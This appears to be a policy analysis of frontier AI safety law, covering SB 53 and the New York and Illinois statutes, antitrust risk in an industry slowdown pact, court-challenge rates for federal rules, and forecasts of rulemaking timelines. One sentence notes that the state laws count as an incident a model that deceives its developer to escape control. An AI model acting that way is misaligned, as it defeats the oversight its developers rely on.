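The frontier laws will affect companies that lag behind common industry practice, as the stability control rule did. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and xAI released Grok 4 that July but didn't publish its card until weeks later. Either company would now risk a penalty under SB 53 for doing the same.

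The laws also turn a company's promises into legal duties. A large developer that breaks its own published framework violates SB 53 and can owe up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for later violations. Those sums are small for a company with revenue above $500 million, and a company can rewrite its framework. In April 2025 OpenAI added a passage to its framework saying it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. SB 53 would require a company to publish and justify such a change but would not forbid it.

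Incident reporting departs further from earlier practice, but the duty is narrower than it looks. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that state laws generally define a critical safety incident as one involving actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, or a model that deceived its developer to escape control. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, which injured nobody, might not count. Aviation regulators learn a lot from near misses, but an AI regulator will probably hear about few under these laws.

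The Illinois audit is the most demanding duty in the three laws, and if one of them ends up in court, the audit is the most likely reason. But it is not technology-forcing, because an auditor checks whether a company complied with the act and its own framework, and a company can pass without making its models safer. Developers also have about 18 months' notice.

Following industry practice may work less well for AI than it did for cars. Stability control protects the person who buys the car, so buyers wanted it and manufacturers would have adopted it widely without a rule. A safeguard that stops a model from helping to make a biological weapon protects strangers, and few customers will pay extra for it. The braking pledge left out pedestrians, which is a small sign of this problem. A legislature that waits for the market to adopt safeguards against catastrophe before requiring them may wait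 a long time.

Voluntary testing resembles the braking pledge more closely than the state laws do. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to let a US government institute test their models before and after release. In 2025 the testers found security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which the company fixed. But a company can leave such an agreement, and the testers cannot stop a release. The June 2026 federal order extended the voluntary approach, though export controls made it look less voluntary within days.

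### When rivals agree

Voluntary agreements have a legal risk that rules do not. Competitors that agree to hold something back may break antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that restrain competition.

From the mid-1950s, American carmakers pooled their research on smog controls and shared patents free of charge, saying this would solve the problem faster. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four main manufacturers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed not to compete on pollution controls and to install them only on dates they had all accepted. They had told California, for instance, that exhaust controls could not be ready before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices from outside suppliers in 1964, the carmakers fitted their own to the 1966 models.

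The automakers settled later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing. The decree barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and limited their exchange of technical secrets and their joint statements to regulators about emissions standards. Cities, states and farmers then sued for damages or for a court order to retrofit older cars, and mostly lost.

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers nationwide. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their allegation that the companies agreed on 12 September to slow AI development. That day, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis each publicly expressed support. The plaintiffs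 argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less.

Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, adds that the plaintiffs object to an agreement among the companies. They accept that each company may slow down alone. They also accept lobbying for regulation or an antitrust exemption, which the law has long allowed.

The smog case rested on more than a decade of joint work under a written agreement. The subscribers' evidence is a day of public statements and an open letter from July that employees of several labs signed. Judges normally dismiss an antitrust claim if the facts fit independent decisions as well as they fit an agreement, and four executives can all say they like an idea without agreeing to anything. The subscribers filed six days after the essay, so they will also struggle to show that any product had gotten worse.

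The carmakers allegedly held back a safety device, whereas the AI companies talked about holding back their products to make them safer. That moral difference may matter less in court than most people expect. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, which the society had defended as necessary for public safety. The Court held that competitors cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, so good intentions would be a weak defence if the AI companies signed a pact to slow down.

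Amodei seems to have seen the problem, since he asked the government in the essay for a narrow waiver covering safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. His position is reasonable if each company improves its own safeguards, but risky if the companies start setting a common pace.

Companies can face an antitrust investigation even when they agree to do more for the public. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the Trump administration wanted. The Justice Department investigated the agreement but dropped the matter a few months later. The braking pledge prompted no such investigation, probably because it put more equipment into cars and a federal agency had organised it. Testing agreements carry even less antitrust risk, because each company signs with the government rather than with its rivals.

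Legislators who want to avoid lawsuits have a strong reason to require what leading developers already do, and developers who want to adopt stricter measures together have a reason to ask for a law. If a fourth state or the federal government imposes binding safety duties on frontier developers before the end of 2028, there is about an 85% chance that the first such law or rule will not be technology-forcing. A law or rule is technology-forcing if it makes developers meet a safety level that none of the leading models on sale met when officials adopted it. New duties to publish, report or hire auditors would not count.

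## How often challenges succeed and how long rules take

Opponents sue over about one in five of the largest federal rules, and courts reject all or part of fewer than one in ten. The disputes over airbags, cigarettes and asbestos are a poor guide to how often companies fight, because they became famous for lasting decades.

### The 80% figure

In the 1980s William Ruckelshaus, who headed EPA twice, began telling audiences that 80% of the agency's decisions ended up in court. Scholars, judges and members of Congress repeated the figure for years, and it strengthened the case for a 1990 law that encouraged agencies to negotiate rules with the affected companies.

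In research published in 1997, Cary Coglianese looked for the evidence behind the number, and EPA staff told him it was a ballpark estimate. He found that EPA issued 1,568 rules from 1987 to 1991, excluding corrections and technical amendments. Opponents brought 411 cases against it in the appeals courts, where challenges to its rules must be filed, a rate of 26%. Ruckelshaus may have meant only significant rules, so Coglianese also checked 220 of those, issued under the air pollution and hazardous waste laws between 1980 and 1991. Opponents had challenged 77 of them, or 35%.

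Negotiating rules with the affected parties did not do much to prevent lawsuits or save time. EPA had finished 12 negotiated rules by then, and opponents sued over six. An industry group signed the negotiators' closing statement on asbestos in school buildings and sued anyway. The 12 rules took 2.8 years on average, compared with about three years for EPA's other substantial rules. The sample is tiny, but a government that invites AI companies to help write a rule should not count on avoiding a lawsuit.

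Many suits also end before a judge decides them. Wagner, in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*, examined all 90 of EPA's rules on toxic air pollutants and found that courts had reviewed only 8%. Coglianese and Walters (2020), in *Litigating EPA Rules*, covered the agency's first fifty years and found modest rates of review and reversal throughout. They think EPA's staff learned early how to write rules that survive.

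The newest count, *Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts* by Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto, is less reassuring for regulators. It covers all 1,870 "major" rules from 1996 to the end of the first Trump administration, mostly rules that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. Opponents challenged 397 of them, or 21%. The rate rose from 17% of the Clinton administration's rules to 28% of Trump's. Opponents challenged 18% of the health department's major rules and 76% of EPA's.

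So Ruckelshaus was nearly right about EPA's biggest rules, though wrong about its rules in general. A federal rule on frontier AI models would probably count as major, and the companies it covered could easily afford to sue.

### A phase-out that producers accepted

CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to halve production, and in 1990 they agreed to end it. American producers did not sue to stop the phase-out, and their production stopped almost completely at the end of 1995, eight years after the treaty.

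The producers were not unusually public-spirited. DuPont, the largest, resisted limits for about a decade and cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely. It endorsed international limits in 1986.

By then DuPont expected to have substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. Only five companies made CFCs in the United States, so regulators could work out the details with them directly. The companies also stood to gain from the limits. CFCs were a cheap commodity that made up about 2% of DuPont's sales, while the replacements would be patented and more expensive, and a ban would move every customer to them at once.

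The history of the replacements supports this explanation. Many were HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. In 2015 EPA used the same part of the Clean Air Act to make manufacturers stop using HFCs in many products. Two HFC producers, Mexichem and Arkema, sued and won most of their case in 2017. Honeywell and Chemours, a DuPont spinoff, had invested in the next generation of chemicals and went to court to defend the rule. In 2020 Congress passed a law phasing down HFCs, with broad industry support.

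Electronic stability control for cars had a similar history, since manufacturers were already selling it when the government required it. By contrast, car makers had no cheap substitute they wanted to sell in place of the airbag, cigarette makers had no safer cigarette, and asbestos had dozens of uses, some without a good replacement.

Frontier AI has few producers, and the largest might gain from audit requirements that smaller rivals struggle to afford. But nobody sells a safer model that does the same work and earns more money. Companies are likely to accept paperwork rules, much as DuPont accepted the Montreal Protocol, and to resist rules that hold back their best product.

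### How the government fares in court

Courts had ruled on 320 of the challenged major rules when Dimenstein and colleagues counted, and 49% of those survived completely. If the other 51% lost at least in part, that is about 163, or 9% of all 1,870 rules.

The share of challenged rules that survived completely fell from 63% under Clinton to 31% under the first Trump administration, then rose to about 41% under Biden in the same researchers' later count. Davis Noll (2021), in *Tired of Winning*, covered agency actions more broadly and found that the first Trump administration won only 23% of its cases, compared with about 70% for earlier administrations.

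Companies win less often than those figures suggest, because many of the Trump administration's defeats came in suits by states and environmental groups against attempts to loosen rules. State Farm had won the same kind of suit in the airbag case. *What We Learned From 25,775 Environmental Lawsuits*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that firms won just over a third of the suits they brought against anyone other than another firm.

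The Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* ruling ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, which should have made it harder for agencies to win in court. Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, sorted 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months after the ruling. They wrote for the Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation.

| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency won |
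|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling had settled the meaning | 5 | 5 |
| The court found the words clear | 19 | 4 |
| The court found that Congress had left the choice to the agency | 18 | 16 |
| The words were unclear and the court chose the best reading | 49 | 27 |
| All cases | 91 | 52 |

Agencies won 57% of these cases. They did better before the ruling. Barnett and Walker (2017), in *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, found that appeals courts upheld 71% of 1,558 agency interpretations between 2003 and 2013.

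Advocates disagree about what the drop means. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) presents it as welcome proof that judges are again deciding what the law says. But a Justice Department lawyer said in January that appeals courts had mostly kept siding with agencies, according to *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (Lucero, 2026).

The 57% figure is a weak basis for predicting whether a safety rule will survive in court. Some of the 91 cases were about the meaning of phrases such as "crime of child abuse", which have little to do with regulating an industry. Goodwin and Holm also counted a win whenever the court accepted the agency's reading of the law, even if it then threw out the rule for another reason.

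Stiglitz (2026), in *Deference Realities*, used AI language models to classify about 500,000 published federal rulings going back to 1875, and found no consistent link between the official doctrine on deference and how often agencies won. Stiglitz suggests that judges have too many cases to interpret every statute from scratch, so they tend to go along with the agency whatever the doctrine, and that judges who care about a case can usually reach the result they want under any doctrine. Agencies may also write bolder rules when they expect lenient judges, which would hide a real effect of the doctrine.

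The table is still useful to anyone drafting an AI statute. Agencies won 16 of 18 cases in which the court thought Congress had deliberately left them room, and 4 of 19 in which it thought the words were clear. Better drafting would not produce the whole difference, because a judge who has already decided against an agency may be quicker to call the words clear. But Congress can easily leave an agency room by including a phrase such as "as the Secretary finds appropriate".

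### After an agency loses

Agencies often keep a policy after losing in court. Law professors Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott studied a large sample of appeals-court rulings from the 1960s to the 1980s. They reported in 1990 that when a court sent a decision back to the agency, the challenger eventually got major changes in about 40% of cases. Many of those disputes concerned a single company or person, so the figure is an imperfect guide to challenges against rules.

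Jordan (2000), in *Ossification Revisited*, studied rules that the D.C. Circuit sent back to agencies for poor reasoning between 1985 and 1995. The agencies generally carried out their policies in the end, and Jordan concluded that judges obstruct rulemaking less than critics claim. Benzene fits this pattern, because OSHA eventually imposed the same limit that the Supreme Court had rejected. But OSHA did so seven years after the ruling, a delay that a count of final outcomes would miss.

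Agencies have less reason to hurry if the court leaves the faulty rule in force while they fix it. Daugirdas found that they generally respond slowly to such rulings and occasionally do not respond at all.

Agencies now also prepare to lose in court. Richard Revesz, who led the White House's regulatory review office for the last two years of the Biden administration, documents in *New Challenges for Federal Regulations* (2025) that agencies increasingly explained in the rule itself how each part could work alone. If a judge strikes down one part, the others then have a better chance of surviving. An AI rule that combined incident reports, audits and limits on release would be a good candidate for this approach.

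### How long a rule takes

The Government Accountability Office's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covers all 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. It measures the time from when OSHA publicly began work on each standard to when it issued the final rule.

| Decade | Standards issued | Average months, start to final rule | Average months, proposal to final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
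| 1980s | 24 | 70 | 30 |
| 1990s | 23 | 118 | 50 |
| 2000s | 10 | 91 | 36 |
| All, including one from 2010 | 58 | 93 | 39 |

OSHA's rules took an average of seven years and nine months, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. Officials and experts blamed growing procedural requirements, changing priorities and the strict review that OSHA's rules get in court.

The nine OSHA standards with deadlines set by Congress or a judge took 55 months on average, while the other 49 took about 100. Part of that gap comes from statutes that let OSHA skip steps, such as public comment, for at least three of the nine.

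OSHA is unusually slow at making rules. Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* puts the median time from the first official notice of a proposed rule to the final version at 401 days, in a sample of roughly 350 rules. Only six took more than ten years. The calculation excludes time lost to lawsuits. EPA rules finalised in the early 2000s took an average of one and a half to two years from proposal to final version.

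### Is ossification real?

Many administrative lawyers believe in ossification, the claim that court review and added procedure have made rulemaking slow and rare. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested this claim twice. Their *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) used data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that agencies issued many rules fairly quickly. Extra procedures seemed to speed rules up, although the effect faded or reversed as a proposal aged. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) suggests that the reversal may occur because White House review does little to an ordinary rule but slows one already stuck in a political fight.

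*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) compared Interior Department rules from 1950 to 1975 with those from 1975 to 1990. In 1950, most of the procedures blamed for slowing rulemaking did not yet exist. Rules took longer in the later period, but the paper found fairly weak evidence that this was a serious or widespread problem.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, objected to the study's choice of rules and years and to its standard for calling a process slow. The first two objections are strong. The Interior Department issues many small rules on matters such as hunting seasons and public land, while the ossification thesis is about large, contested ones. A study that ends in 1990 also cannot show the effect of laws that Congress added in 1996 and 2000. The third objection is weaker. In a summary for the GW Regulatory Studies Center, Pierce relied on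 the "veritable army" of experts on particular agencies who think ossification is harmful, but those experts mostly study the hard cases.

Mashaw and Harfst, who are on the case-study side, describe the debate over how long rules take as one between people who count rules across the whole government and people who follow one agency closely. Both sides can be right, because most rules are routine and move quickly, while a few important ones take a decade.

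The counts also make rulemaking look easier than it is, because a study of finished rules omits those that an agency abandoned or was deterred from proposing. OSHA had been working on a limit for silica dust since 1997 and still had not issued one when GAO reported in 2012, so silica did not lengthen the average. The number of standards issued per decade may be a better sign of trouble. OSHA's fell by more than half, but EPA's did not collapse in the same way. Coglianese and Walters note that EPA has issued tens of thousands of rules and see little evidence of ossification there.

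### A scoreboard of suits against state laws

These figures all concern federal agencies, but most of the AI rules that companies are fighting are state statutes. Suits over state laws on social media and children are the closest comparison, because they raise the same free-speech claims and began a few years earlier.

The first table lists leading cases in which a federal trial judge issued a final ruling. "Blocked" means the judge permanently barred the state from enforcing the law against at least the companies or people who sued.

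| State law | Claim | Final ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas: age checks on social media | Speech, vagueness | Blocked, March 2025 |
| Ohio: parental consent for social media | Speech, vagueness | Blocked, April 2025 |
| California AB 2655: platforms must act against election deepfakes | Override by federal law | Blocked, August 2025 |
| California AB 2839: limits on election deepfakes | Speech | Blocked, August 2025 |
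| Louisiana: age checks on social media | Speech | Blocked, December 2025 |

The second table covers cases with no final ruling. Its last column gives the position after the latest known order.

| State law | Court | Claim | Stage and result | Can the state enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI act | Trial court | Speech, due process, equal protection, interstate trade | On hold by agreement | No |
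| California AB 2013: training data | Ninth Circuit | Speech, trade secrets, vagueness | Injunction denied; appeal argued | Yes |
| Minnesota: nudification tools | Eighth Circuit | Speech | Injunction denied, then granted during appeal | No |
| Minnesota: election deepfakes | Eighth Circuit | Speech | Injunction denied | Yes |
| Utah: social media and minors | Trial court | Speech | Injunction granted, 2024 | No |
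| Georgia: parental consent for social media | Trial court | Speech | Injunction granted, 2025 | No |
| Tennessee: parental consent for social media | Trial court | Speech | Injunction denied, 2025 | Yes |
| Mississippi: age checks on social media | Supreme Court | Speech | Injunction granted, then lifted, 2025 | Yes |
| Florida: social media accounts for children | Eleventh Circuit | Speech | Injunction granted, then lifted, 2025 | Yes |
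| Texas: age checks in app stores | Fifth Circuit | Speech | Injunction granted, then lifted | Yes |
| California: personalised feeds | Trial court | Speech | Injunction denied, 2026 | Yes |

The states lost all five final rulings but can enforce seven of the 11 laws still in dispute. This is partly because the cases that finish first tend to be the ones judges find easy. Trial judges also made all five final rulings, and appeals courts can reverse them. In the second table, trial judges ruled on an injunction in ten cases, and higher courts undid the result in four, three times in the state's favor. The exception is Minnesota's nudification ban, where the challenge rests on speech alone, according to AI Challenge Watch.

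NetChoice's record has become more mixed since 2024, when Korey Clark, writing for LexisNexis, counted nine injunctions in ten suits. In 2025 it won final rulings in Arkansas, Ohio and Louisiana and an injunction in Georgia. But a judge in Tennessee declined to block that state's law, and higher courts let Mississippi and Florida enforce laws that trial judges had blocked. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit mostly rejected its challenge to California's limits on personalised feeds, partly because each company's feed works differently, so NetChoice could not argue for all of them at once. Google, Meta and TikTok then sued on their own behalf and lost the first ruling.

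The Supreme Court also made the law less favorable to the challengers in June 2025, when it upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. It applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the strict scrutiny that NetChoice usually asks for. States now cite the ruling to defend age checks on social media, although pornography is a special case because minors have no right to see it.

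Six of the 16 laws concern AI. Of those, only California's two deepfake laws have received a final ruling, and both dealt with political speech, which courts protect most strongly. No final ruling covers a law that requires a developer to test, document or report on its model.

### When would a federal AI rule begun in 2027 bind?

If a federal agency with clear authority publicly starts work on a rule for frontier models on 1 July 2027, the rule would take 13 months in the fast case, based on Cato's median, and 93 months in the slow case, based on OSHA's average. The middle case is 45 months, about halfway between the three years EPA once needed for a substantial rule and the 55 months OSHA needed when it had a deadline.

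Companies also need time to comply after the rule is final. A major rule normally gives them at least about two months' notice, and a demanding one commonly gives a year.

| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of work to final rule | 13 months | 45 months | 93 months |
| Notice to companies | 2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Rewrite after losing in court | None | None | 39 months |
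| Total | 15 months | 51 months | 144 months |
| Rule binds | October 2028 | October 2031 | July 2039 |

The slow case includes 39 months for a rewrite, OSHA's average from proposal to final rule. The chance of a rewrite depends on how often opponents sue and how often they win. Opponents challenged 28% of the first Trump administration's major rules and 76% of EPA's, so 50% is a reasonable guess for an AI rule. About half of the major rules that courts decide lose at least in part, which puts the chance of a serious defeat at about 25%. That may be a little high because some defeats are minor. If a defeat forced a rewrite in the middle case, the rule would bind in January 2035. Averaged over all outcomes, lawsuits add about ten months, much less than the 45 months the agency spends writing the rule.

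The fast and slow cases are almost 11 years apart, and the data behind them come from rules on chemicals, machinery and pollution. AI rules could take less time if Congress set a short deadline after a frightening incident, or more time because a new office would have to hire its experts first.

A change of president could matter more than any of these numbers. President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress and president can cancel rules that the previous administration finished in roughly its last five or six months. According to Revesz, the Biden administration tried to finish its priority rules by about April of its final year for this reason. An agency that began in July 2027 would have nine months to meet the same April target. Even in the fast case, it would finish the rule in August 2028, close to the cut-off.

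Developers work on a much shorter cycle. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, or about one every three months. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and was preparing GPT-5.6 ten months later. At Anthropic's pace, a company would release five models before the rule became binding in the fast case, 17 in the middle case and 48 in the slow one. A threshold officials set in 2027, such as a number of training operations, would have to make sense for all those models. An agency could avoid some of this problem by writing duties that do not depend on a particular technology, such as reporting incidents, and by updating the technical details separately.

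If a federal agency begins an ordinary rulemaking on frontier models in 2027, with public notice and comment, there is about a 75% chance that no developer will have to comply with any substantive duty in the resulting rule before 2030. This forecast excludes export controls and emergency orders, because agencies can issue them without notice and comment.
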